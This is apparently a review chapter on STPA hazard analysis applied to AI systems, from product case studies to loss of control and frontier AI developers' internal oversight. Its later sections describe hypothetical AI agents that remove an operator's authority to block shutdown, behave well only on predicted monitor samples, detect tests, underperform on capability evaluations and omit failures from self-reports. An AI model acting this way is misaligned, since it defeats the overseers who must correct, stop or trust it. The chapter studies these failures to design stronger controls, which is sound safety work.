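The evidence on how much time and effort STPA takes is mixed. Sulaman and Beer spent about the same time on their analyses, though they estimated this only afterwards. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, Sulaman had rated the effort of the original STPA as moderate. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the defence company L3Harris found that STPA identified relevant hazards six times faster than standard techniques, and a Boeing team found the standard techniques more complex and costly than STPA.

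Finding hazards at a faster rate doesn't necessarily shorten the analysis. If one team lists 10 hazards in 100 hours and another lists 60, the second team is six times faster but spends just as many hours. The company then has to examine 50 more hazards, which may take longer than the analysis did. Koivisto's long list of scenarios for the Loviisa plant posed the same problem.

A small analysis can take little staff time. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selected training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over about four months, or roughly 50 hours of their combined time. An AI company could spend that much time on almost any product, but analysing a model with many users, tools and safeguards would take much more.

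Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than time. BAE, another defence company, reported that STPA needed less training than other techniques. Thomas and Van Houdt write that a successful project should have an expert facilitator, who usually needs years of experience leading large STPA projects. Both could be true if most of the team needs only a short course and the facilitator needs years of practice. Requiring an expert also makes STPA harder to test, because its supporters can blame a poor result on the facilitator. Those planning a comparison should therefore agree beforehand on who counts as qualified.

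Google began training staff in STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. The students found examples such as the Mars Polar Lander interesting but didn't see how they applied to software, so the company built courses around its own systems. A three-day workshop filled up within days of being announced, but only about half of those who registered came. Most attendees enjoyed it and remained interested in STPA but never tried it on their own systems, so Google made short recorded lessons with homework to get engineers to start analysing their own software as they learned.

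## Case studies of AI products and agents

AI products learn much of their behaviour from data, whereas most of the systems in the industrial case studies followed rules that engineers had written. People also disagree about which effects of AI products count as harm. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three products to examine how well it handles these difficulties. They turned what they learned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

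A Dutch hospital is developing the first product, which warns doctors when a preterm infant may have late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening illness. It uses linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning, and a doctor decides how to respond to each warning. The second, an artificial pancreas for people with diabetes, is a Canadian research project. Its controller would use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) to work out each patient's insulin doses, and would deliver them without human approval. The third is text-to-image software, which some artists use to make storyboards for videos.

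The analysts knew much more about some of these products than others. For the sepsis tool, they had one preliminary meeting with its developers and relied mainly on a published paper. For the insulin controller, they met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom worked on insulin. For the image software, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with fifteen. None of these sources let them check the hazards they identified against a record of incidents. The hospital was running the sepsis tool in the background without doctors using it, and the insulin controller was still at the research stage.

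### From a loss to a requirement

Rismani and colleagues drew three system boundaries for each product, which gave them nine control structures. For the sepsis tool, the boundaries enclosed data preparation, model development and use on the ward.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss | An infant dies or comes to harm |
| Hazard | The training data include information that exists only because a doctor already suspected sepsis |
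| Control action | The data team chooses which clinical variables to use |
| Unsafe control action | The team chooses unsuitable variables |
| Loss scenario | The team did not ask physicians which data to collect or how to process them |

Suppose the hospital's records show when a doctor ordered a blood test for sepsis. A model trained on those orders could score well on old records by detecting when a doctor already suspected sepsis. On the ward, its warnings would come after the doctor's suspicion, too late to serve as early warnings.

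PHASE stops at loss scenarios and does not cover writing requirements, but a requirement follows easily from this scenario. A physician who treats preterm infants must review every variable before training, and the data team must remove any that staff record only after they suspect sepsis. This would take little effort, and an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because the test records would contain the same clue. Experienced data scientists know this mistake as label leakage, so a careful team could have caught it without STPA.

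### What PHASE changes

PHASE's largest change to step 1 is to ask analysts to consider three kinds of loss: safety-critical losses such as injury, performance-related losses such as wasted time or a damaged reputation, and sociotechnical losses such as loss of privacy or justice. It does this because people disagree about many of the harms attributed to AI, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. To find sociotechnical losses, analysts consult regulations, published lists of algorithmic harms, and the people the product affects.

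The opacity of AI models affects where analysts draw the system boundary. Developers choose a model's data, design and filters, but those who spoke to Rismani and colleagues said they had limited insight into what a model learns and limited control over it. A boundary around the model alone would contain little that anyone could change, so PHASE draws boundaries around the work of developing and using the product. For general-purpose software, it also narrows "use" to one task, such as making a storyboard, because otherwise analysts can't tell who could prevent a given hazard.

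In step 2, PHASE allows the same component to have different roles. If doctors are free to ignore a sepsis tool's warnings, the doctor is the controller and the warnings are feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to act on the warnings, the tool becomes a controller above the doctor. The analysts drew both versions of the control structure. This is useful because a hospital could change its policy without changing the software, and testing the model would not reveal that the hazards had changed.

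Step 3 needed the least change. The analysts found that unsafe control actions mostly came from malfunctions, poor design decisions or misuse, and bad coordination between teams.

Uncertainty about what a model can do matters most in step 4. PHASE adds scenarios in which a product changes faster than its safeguards do, because of retraining, updates or wider use. Rismani and colleagues call these scenarios unique to AI and say traditional STPA doesn't typically consider them. This understates what the original method covers, since Leveson and Thomas already call for a hazard analysis of every planned change and leading indicators for unplanned ones. The three case summaries contain few clear examples of such scenarios. In the closest one, a team reuses old filter settings in a new image product.

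The guideline's worked example has some weaknesses that beginners might copy. It concerns COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One unsafe control action is that the judge enters incorrect information, and its stated context is that the judge enters the required data. This restates the action without giving the circumstances that make it dangerous. One of the hazards, "The judge misuses the system", is almost circular.

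### Testing the four reported benefits

Rismani and colleagues report that PHASE helps analysts find hazards at the level of the whole system, account for social harms, trace each harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep up with new hazards as a product changes. This is their own judgement of analyses they carried out themselves, and they don't compare PHASE with unmodified STPA or another method. They also tried the guideline with graduate students and used the feedback to improve it, but they did not measure what the students found.

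The sepsis model could pass an accuracy audit even though a doctor who trusts it too much will miss a sick infant. That is a good reason to analyze the whole system rather than the model alone, but it doesn't show that analysts need STPA to do so.

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of the image software, applied both STPA and a rival method, FMEA, to three parts of the software's development and use. The lead author spent about 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

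| Part | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with safety filters | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals happen to be equal, but they count different things. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, including those of particular social groups. They noticed only with STPA that the ethics and safety team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. They also traced one problem to a lack of feedback to the product team, which never saw the results from the filter that checks finished images.

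This is some evidence that STPA helps with organisational hazards. However, for the training data, the analysts applied FMEA only to six filtering steps, which left out the teams. If they had added "agree on the filtering requirements" as a seventh step, they would have had to ask how it could go wrong as part of the FMEA. One row of their worksheet gives a missing requirement as the cause of a failure. The same people used both methods, so ideas could carry over from one analysis to the other. Still, a control structure gives teams an obvious place in the analysis.

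**Social harms.** Analysts using PHASE can trace a social harm only after somebody has listed it as a loss. The insulin controller was developed partly because clinical trials often leave out minority patients and people with several illnesses, so standard doses may suit them less well. But the four losses listed in that case are injury, quality of life, efficiency and money, with no mention of unequal treatment. The analysts listed 17 unsafe control actions for the pump and its controller and found none directly related to social or ethical risks. When they analysed the algorithm's design, they did recognise that unrepresentative training data could lead to wrong doses for some patients. In the sepsis case, the summary refers to a loss of "equity (L5)", but L5 on the list is loss of quality, and equity isn't listed.

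In the case of the image software, Rismani and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that artists worry about companies training models on their work and about losing their livelihoods. The analysis included neither worry among its six losses, which were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysts had invited only artists who already worked with these models, and they excluded how developers had obtained the images from the system boundary. The contested harms that an STPA covers therefore depend heavily on whom the analysts consult.

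Listing a contested harm doesn't settle the dispute over it. An image filter can limit artists' creativity if it is strict and lets harmful pictures through if it is loose. An STPA analyst can record both settings as unsafe, but somebody still has to choose one. Rismani and colleagues noted that political artists may even want to upset their audience. *E-LENS* (2025) also takes a broad view of losses, giving fairness, assets and reputation as examples. Unless stakeholders rank such losses, a company's reputation counts as much in the analysis as justice for a defendant.

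The PHASE paper concedes that the guideline can't force anyone to be thorough, but argues that an explicit list makes omissions visible and open to challenge. The argument is reasonable, and the omission of livelihoods is a good example, but the list only helps if people outside the team see it.

The links between losses, commands and causes are a strength for accountability. If a doctor misses a case of sepsis, investigators could use them to ask whether the cause lay in the data, the model, the doctor's understanding of the alarm, or some combination. But the three cases don't show anyone using the links this way. An analysis without requirements also doesn't specify who must do what.

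Nobody checked whether the analysis of any of the three products still held after a change. Analysts could update the diagrams when a model or policy changes, but the study provides no evidence that a company would do so, or that the update would reveal a new danger in time.

Rismani and colleagues also acknowledge that a diagram of commands and feedback poorly represents people who make decisions together or influence each other socially. None of their cases involves an AI agent, which plans its own actions and carries them out with software tools.

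### A calendar agent that reveals too much

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. Its three tools list calendar events, change an event and send an email. A user adds an appointment for noon the next day to be treated for a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and reveals the appointment. There is no attacker, and every tool works properly.

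To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues first list stakeholders and losses, as an STPA analyst would. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The attendees value timely communication, so another is a delay in hearing about changes. They derive two requirements from these losses. Emails must contain only essential details, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify attendees of every change.

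A language model might misunderstand or ignore such requirements, so the next step is to turn them into rules that ordinary software can enforce:

1. The details of an event are private to everyone who isn't attending it, and so is anything derived from them. An email must not contain data that are private from its recipient.
2. After every change to an event, the agent's next action must be to send one email to each attendee.

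Enforcing the first rule requires *information flow control*, in which software labels data and uses the labels to decide where the data may go. For example, it can stop anything labelled "private" from reaching a tool that sends messages outside the company. Separate software would check each tool call before it runs, so safety would not depend on whether the agent follows its rules. This software could handle a call in four ways.

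- **Block it**, if private data would flow into an email.
- **Require it**, if the agent has changed an event and must notify the attendees.
- **Allow it without asking**, if it is the first notification to an attendee after a change.
- **Ask the user**, if it is unclear whether private information belongs in the email.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that has only minimal, optional descriptions of what each tool does. Doshi and colleagues would require every tool to carry labels stating its capabilities, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A company could probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

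They tested the idea in Alloy, the language Jackson used to analyse the door interlock. The search quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email when the rules were absent, but found none among the sequences it checked when they were in place. Under the rules, the simulated agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the participants. This shows that the rules can work together in a simplified model with a limited number of steps. The test did not involve a real agent. The software that would intercept tool calls has not been built, and nobody has yet measured how often it would interrupt users with questions.

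A real system might interrupt users often. The agent moved Bob's meeting because of the private appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. A strict reading of the first rule would keep "3 p.m." out of the email that the second rule requires. Either the user has to approve sharing the time, or the developers have to make an exception for it.

Doshi and colleagues use only part of STPA, going from stakeholders to requirements without drawing a control structure or checking each command for the four unsafe forms. They mention that the agent might move a high-priority meeting or delete a critical event, but neither rule prevents these actions. An analyst who took "change an event" through step 3 would probably think of both problems. The approach suits agents with narrow tasks. For a general-purpose agent, they acknowledge, safe behaviour is hard to specify precisely.

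### Long lists and the whole lifecycle

Analysts who count any disappointment as a loss can end up with far more hazards than a company can deal with. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using a language model for much of the listing. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholder, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. They then merged the hazards into 50, still well above the maximum of about ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend.

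Some of the 50 hazards are missing remedies more than hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard. Hong and colleagues designed controls for three of the 50: poor personalisation, the lack of monitoring and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not choose the chatbot recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. They were only illustrating the method, but a company with the same list could just as easily spend its time on the wrong hazards.

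The later steps were more useful. The first design included a monitoring dashboard, but the analysts found that nothing ensured an operator would check it regularly or keep paying attention after too many alerts. Google's outage, in which nobody was watching the indicators, had a similar cause.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended STPA across a product's development. They analysed a highway driving system from the design of training scenes through to deployment, as well as modules inside the driving model. They argue that traditional STPA covers only operation and would have missed most of the unsafe control actions they present. But control structures in STPA often include a branch for development, so they are comparing their method with a narrow version of STPA. In their table of methods, they rate UniSTPA at least as highly as STPA on every measure of capability, but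 they ran no test to support the ratings.

### Measuring a learned controller

A neural network that flies a drone has no separate command for "avoid the tree", so it is hard to list its control actions. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the mission into phases and analyse each one. Their simulated drone carries a package through a forest, and the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then look for loss scenarios by experiment, changing conditions such as the wind and recording what happens.

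| Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful obstacle avoidance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

In still air, replacing the single tree with a cluster of three lowered the drone's success rate to 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions similar to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and winds of up to 4.5 metres per second.

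The experiment measures how often a scenario occurs, which an ordinary STPA does not. But the safety limit is hard to accept. A 95% success rate means that the drone fails about once in 20 attempts at the top of the supposedly safe range. Even in still air with a single tree, it came closer to the tree than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. The analysts had defined this as a hazard, but they counted these flights as successes because the drone didn't crash.

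The results also provide little evidence about whether STPA was necessary, since anyone testing an outdoor drone would probably try it in wind. A better test would be whether the analysis leads to a safer drone. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in stronger winds and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they left the results for a later paper.

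## How human control over an AI system can be lost

The drone's developers knew what they wanted it to do and could count its crashes. Many researchers fear that people could lose all ability to direct, correct or stop more capable systems, which they call *loss of control*. STPA seems a natural way to study this danger because STAMP explains every accident by inadequate control, but AI researchers don't agree on what the term "loss of control" means.

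The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control can be active, when the systems undermine human control, or passive, when people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found no agreed definition that policymakers could act on, and none they could adopt from defence, aviation or nuclear power. It instead proposed three degrees of severity, ranging from harm below the national level to extreme and permanent damage. At the mild end, according to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), even a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a loss of control.

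*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) follows STAMP in defining loss of control as a system no longer staying within its safety constraints. By this definition, the chatbot company lost control as soon as its model recommended adult doses for children, although the release manager could have withdrawn the model at any time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count that case as loss of control. An analyst who cares about this narrower meaning can add a constraint that people must always be able to stop the system. Otherwise the analysis may list many ways for things to go wrong without showing which of them people could not recover from.

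### The loop, part by part

Barrett and colleagues study a simple feedback loop in which human controllers supervise a system that contains an AI model. The controllers act on the system through *actuators*, the means of carrying out a command, such as new instructions for the model, a replacement model or an emergency shutdown. *Sensors* provide information about what the system is doing. Barrett and colleagues ask how an advanced AI could make each part of the loop fail. The examples below are invented unless a source is named.

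**The decision rule** is how the controller chooses commands. One AI-specific cause of failure is dependence. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve payments and dismisses the staff who used to do it. Managers then learn that the system is approving fraudulent payments. They have a working off switch, but they leave the system running because switching it off would stop every payment.

**The process model** is wrong if the controller misunderstands what the AI learned in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Anyone who had tested it only with the coin in its usual place would have believed that it had learned to collect coins. Controllers can also misjudge an AI's ability. If they overestimate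 it, they may give the AI work it can't do.

**The controlled process** may not carry out a command. Suppose a company rewards an AI sales agent for closing deals and later tells it to stop offering discounts. The agent keeps offering them because they help it close deals. Barrett and colleagues also include an AI that ignores a command because obeying would break a safety constraint. Forcing that AI to comply might cause an accident, but the operator may have no easy way to tell whether an AI is disobeying for this reason or for one like the sales agent's.

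**An actuator** can fail if the AI interferes with the check that verifies who is giving orders. For example, an agent that manages a company's servers might be able to edit the list of people allowed to command it. If it removes the operator's name, it will reject the operator's shutdown order as unauthorized.

A sensor can mislead if its information comes from the AI itself. A company might ask an agent to summarise its own work each week, and the summary might leave out the jobs that failed.

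**Delays** matter more when the AI acts much faster than people. If a trading program places 1,000 orders a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to stop it, the program places 30,000 orders in the meantime. In an example from Carlucci and colleagues, a shutdown command arrives after an AI has produced harmful output, because the warning was stuck in a queue or the company's approval procedure was slow. Controllers can try to act before the feedback arrives, but then they have to predict what a complex AI will do, and Barrett and colleagues expect such predictions to be poor.

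### Using the table of prompts

Barrett and colleagues collected these causes in a table of about two dozen rows. An analyst does the first three steps of STPA as usual and finds the loops in the control structure that resemble the simple one. In step 4, the analyst goes through the table and asks whether each cause could occur in the real system. The rows work like HAZOP's guidewords. Here is one row, with entries the chatbot company might write.

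| Column | Generic entry | Chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system breaks a safety constraint | A model in public use gives dangerous medical advice |
| Control action | Continue operation or shut down | Roll back |
| Problem with the action | Not given, or wrong duration | The release manager does not roll back |
| Type of cause | The controller's process model is wrong | The release manager believes that the model gives sound advice |
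| Description | The AI has different goals from the intended ones and obeys only when commands don't interfere with them | The model learned to please users, and is careful only when it recognises a test |
| AI characteristics | Misaligned goals, agency, situational awareness | Training rewarded users' approval, and the model can tell tests from real chats |

An analyst working on one product starts from the hazard and looks for causes, while a regulator could start from a possible cause, such as models being able to recognise tests, and ask what might follow. Barrett and colleagues also hope researchers will use the table to specify which part of which control loop worries them, since two people who both fear "loss of control" may have quite different failures in mind.

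Some rows don't help the analyst much. For example, the column for characteristics of AI includes "human error", which isn't a characteristic of AI and doesn't identify what to fix.

Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in arguing that controls often decay until some event exposes several weaknesses at once. The chatbot's managers, for example, cut the sampling after a quiet three months. Suppose a company has three independent checks on its AI system, and each misses 10% of dangerous faults, so that all three miss 1 fault in 1,000. If each check slips to missing 30%, all three miss 27 in 1,000. With 20 dangerous faults a year, the average wait for one to get through falls from 50 years to about two, and the company may see no incident while the checks are weakening. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits of the controls and a procedure for reviewing changes. Fixing only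 what triggered an accident would leave the checks weak.

### An intelligence agency's chat monitor

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate the table with an invented national intelligence agency that has legal access to the chats of terrorism suspects. An AI agent reads the chats and alerts an intelligence officer if someone seems to be planning a bombing. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and compare the agent's alerts with threats they learn about from other sources. They can adjust the agent, take it out of service or add further screening. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody has identified.

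Many of the resulting scenarios are ordinary organisational problems. The supervisors miscalculate the agent's error rate and make the wrong adjustment. They come to depend on the agent and keep using it despite its mistakes. Testing and approval delay an update while the suspects change how they talk.

Other scenarios depend on what the agent learned. In one, its developers trained it to value privacy, so it doesn't flag chats when doing so would identify someone. In another, it can predict which chats the supervisors will sample, and it follows their instructions only in those. The supervisors see good results, so they don't intervene. This scenario suggests a requirement that supervisors choose their samples at random after the agent has finished, and take the chats directly from the messaging company so that the agent can't alter them.

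Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to use and many of its rows relevant. This is weak evidence that the table is useful, because they wrote it and applied it to a case they had made up. Nobody gave the same case to a team without the table, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their framework with others. They also listed only one loss, leaving out wrongful accusations and invasions of innocent people's privacy, even though one of their scenarios mentions people affected by false alarms.

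### What the simple loop leaves out

The framework covers one control loop while the system is in operation. Barrett and colleagues leave out groups of interacting AI agents, systems that change their own training, arrangements with no single controller, and controllers that combine people and AI. They also exclude malicious people and give little attention to the managers and regulators above the human controller.

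These exclusions remove much of what worries people about loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) gives two examples of losing control by accident. In one, AI agents competing for resources exhaust energy supplies or the money in financial markets before people can intervene. In the other, society depends on AI for so long that people lose essential skills or can't agree to switch the systems off. The bank that won't switch off its payment system is a small version of the second example. But when thousands of organisations depend on AI, each may control its own system without anyone controlling how much society depends on AI overall.

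STPA analyses of AI systems often cover only operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems containing machine learning, and only two modelled development as well as operation. Analyses that leave out development can miss causes of a model's mistakes that lie in its data, design or training. Barrett and colleagues list misaligned goals as a cause, but their control loop leaves out the people who could correct those goals in training.

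*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control differently, as being able to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working feedback loop, but also the ability to set and change goals, enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the environment, and subordinates whose goals fit the overall goal. For example, a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year has a complete feedback loop but won't keep a room warm.

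This definition covers cases that Barrett's loop does not. If AI-written applications flood a benefits office until its staff can no longer pay people on time, the staff have lost control of something they care about, although no AI has taken control. The capacity requirement is also useful for checking a control structure. For example, it could show that the chatbot's release manager needs another command besides "roll back". But Chin and colleagues offer a theory of control rather than a procedure for finding hazards, so their work complements STPA more than it competes with it.

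Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to AI systems far more capable than people. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands, which is in some ways more intelligent than any individual, but they accept that an AI could differ greatly in speed and in the scale of its deception. If such a system can't be controlled, they suggest, its designers might at least learn from the analysis that they shouldn't build it. That would work only if the analysts could recognise that their controls were too weak, which would be hardest with a system they didn't understand.

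### A system that responds to oversight

Step 4 requires analysts to explain why a controller would act unsafely. Engineers analysing an aircraft's brakes know what the brake controller is for and can read its program. The chatbot company can state its own constraint, but its analysts may not know what objective the trained model has learned. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore used experiments. They accept that their tests show which conditions are correlated with unsafe behaviour, not what causes it, and that the tests may miss dangerous cases.

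Experiments also assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. This is reasonable for a drone in the wind but less so for a language model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that models can now often detect tests, which makes the results less trustworthy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A model trained not to evade oversight may instead learn to evade the monitor.

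An agent that behaves well only when it is checked is a worse problem than a faulty sensor. Suppose the intelligence agency's agent mishandles 5% of chats. A random sample of 200 should include about ten of those mistakes. If the agent can predict which chats will be sampled and behaves well in them, the supervisors will find none, even if they check 2,000. FRAM has this problem too. Carlucci and colleagues note that it assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, which would be false of an agent that adapts to evade monitoring.

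STPA's defenders can reply that the method already allows for deliberate causes. The handbook includes sabotage, and a version called STPA-Sec applies the method to security. A false reading can lead to the same unsafe command whether it comes from a loose wire or a saboteur, so an analyst can often find the danger without knowing the motive. Barrett and colleagues add that STPA analysts have long included people in their control structures, even though people can also deceive and their reasoning is hard to inspect. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly compares a scheming AI to a human insider, and warns that an insider may work with an outsider or be manipulated by one. Barrett's framework would not cover such a partnership because it excludes malicious people.

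The reply is right that STPA can include deliberate causes, but the reply doesn't explain how to find them. Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) argue in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA* that neither STPA nor STPA-Sec captures an attacker's intentions and abilities. To represent these, they add an *attack-defence tree*, which starts from the attacker's aim and branches into ways of achieving it, with defences attached. The branches lead to attacks on each part of the control loop and then to weaknesses in particular components. Their example is a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, in which intruders got in through a deceptive email and left the mill unable to shut down a blast furnace.

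An attack tree needs an aim at the top, but a trained model's aims may be unknown. Analysts can partly work around this by putting avoiding shutdown or hiding mistakes at the top, since these would help with many of the aims a model could have. They can also treat any feedback that passes through the AI as possibly false, and require at least one source of information that the AI can't alter, such as the messaging company's own copies of the chats.

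These precautions require a good estimate of what the model can do, but not a theory of its motives. If the analysts underestimate its abilities, they may wrongly consider some feedback independent. They would normally test the model to estimate its abilities, but a model that recognises tests may perform below its real level. If they instead assume that it can get past any safeguard, they have to treat every control in the diagram as failing, and the analysis can't help them choose between a strong safeguard and a weak one.

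## Studies of frontier AI developers as organisations

Analysts can study the managers, rules and records of the company that trains a model, even when the model's aims are unknown. This is especially useful where a company uses its own models to write code, because an AI agent that writes code may be able to change the systems that test and monitor it. Carlucci and colleagues, who examined this situation in June 2026, count control as lost when people at the company can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes AI makes to the company's code, infrastructure, tests or releases in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company can lose control even with a working off switch if using it takes too long.

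The researchers modelled a generic company, pieced together from laws and from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that it restricts access to its models, monitors its agents, has staff review code, limits what agents can run and investigates incidents. They then used three methods to look for what could still go wrong despite these sensible precautions. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan of responsibilities for gaps. STPA searches the control structure for unsafe commands. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways that ordinary variation in work can add up to harm.

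### Tasks without an owner

Fleming developed STECA in a 2015 MIT thesis for systems still in early design. The analyst starts from a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who will run a system, what commands they can give and how they will learn the results. AI companies don't publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. They then made a table listing the controller, command, controlled process and feedback for each control relationship. Where the sources lacked information, they entered "absent" instead of guessing, though they did not count missing information about routine industry practices as a gap.

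The table has 21 rows and 15 controllers: five AI programs, four other automated mechanisms and six human roles. It yielded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public sources are fairly detailed about everyday monitoring and enforcement, and the gaps there are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers have enough time to check all the code that agents write. The sources contain much less about who sets the rules.

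**Four tasks have no named owner.** They are:

- maintaining the policy on what a deployed model may access
- assessing catastrophic risks from internal use and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires some of this work, so outsiders might expect to be able to check who does it.

Four controls enforce rules that have no named author: the access restrictions, the list of commands agents may run without approval, the automated tests for security-related code changes, and the restricted environments in which agents run. Suppose a company grants an agent one small exception to its access rules every week. A reviewer might reasonably approve each one, but after a year the agent has 52 exceptions that nobody would have approved together. For anyone to notice this, somebody has to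 be responsible for the whole set of rules.

A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named officer with the authority to withdraw a model.

This last pattern is weaker than it looks, because another row in the same table gives the safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The sources name no one who can pause or restrict a model after its use has begun, but that gap is already on the list of tasks without an owner. The access policy also appears twice, once as a task without an owner and once as a rule without an author. There are therefore fewer separate gaps than the three patterns suggest.

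A company may also have given someone a task without announcing it, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, so a gap in its public documents need not be a gap in practice. To deal with this, they designed a second stage that compared the requirements from the table with research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They classed each requirement as supported by evidence, violated or unknown, and treated the unknowns as things companies should disclose. But they don't report how many requirements fell into each class, so their results are best read as questions to put to a developer.

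Google staff can limit the authority of at least some of the company's AI agents, a power that a study of safety frameworks could miss. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes agents that repair Google's online services. When the risk is unusually high, the system sends an agent's proposed action to an engineer for approval instead of letting the agent act alone. Engineers can also pause every agent or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone. This doesn't establish who could stop Google's own researchers from using a dangerous new model.

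Modelling a generic company can hide gaps as well as exaggerate them. If one developer publishes who investigates incidents and another publishes who approves releases, the generic company appears to have both roles, so a real developer could have more gaps than the model.

A company might also find missing owners with a simpler tool, the RACI chart, which many managers use to list who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. *STPA for program management*, by two Google employees, lists checking such a chart among the benefits of STPA. STECA has the advantage of also covering feedback. For example, an analyst would ask how the owner of the access policy would learn that exceptions were piling up.

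### A shutdown that comes too late

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses: intellectual property, adherence to the company's own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They concentrated on the loss of intellectual property and the loss of human control.

All six are losses to the developer. Carlucci and colleagues leave out deaths and injuries because they treat them as losses to society, which they place outside the system, and they worried that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse. This choice makes the work manageable, but it departs from Leveson and Thomas's advice to ask everyone with a stake in the system what they value. A company that used this list would consider harm to the public only when it also threatened the company's reputation, income or legal position.

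The eight hazards, in simpler words, are:

1. An agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. AI-generated work enters the company's systems without an effective independent check.
3. Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated systems have filtered them.
4. Safeguards don't match the model's actual abilities or autonomy.
5. An agent works on a problem outside the range for which the company has validated it.
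6. The work moves faster than overseers can detect and stop problems.
7. A model influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it.
8. The company depends on a system in ways that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

The control structure has three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. Together they can issue seven commands, for which the analysts list 22 unsafe control actions. One is the late shutdown mentioned earlier, in which the safety team stops a running copy of the agent only after it has produced harmful output.

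Carlucci and colleagues connect this action to four general loss scenarios. The examples and remedies in this table are invented.

| Scenario | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow procedure | The safety team sees the danger but has to wait for a manager's approval | Let the team shut the agent down first and explain afterwards |
| Delayed feedback | The warning waits in a queue | Give urgent warnings priority |
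| Too many signals | A real warning is one of hundreds of false ones | Improve the alerts or add reviewers |
| Harm has already spread | Other programs have started using the harmful code | Hold new code until checks finish, and prepare a way to remove it |

In the last scenario, even an immediate response to the warning may not be enough, because stopping the agent doesn't remove its code from other programs.

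Late monitoring can delay a shutdown more than the approval step does. Suppose an agent works from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. and makes a harmful change at 10 a.m., but the monitor examines its work only at the end of the session. A person sees the warning 30 minutes later, which is about the delay that Carlucci and colleagues found in public sources, and approval for a shutdown takes another hour. The order comes at 6.30 p.m., after the agent has finished and eight and a half hours after the harmful change. Removing the approval step would save only one hour. If the monitor examined each change immediately and the other delays stayed the same, the order would come at 11.30 a.m.

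Even an hour and a half may be too long, so one of the paper's safety constraints requires the company to slow the agent down or hold back its output whenever oversight can't keep up. This is safer than relying on a quick shutdown, but it reduces the speed that made the agent attractive.

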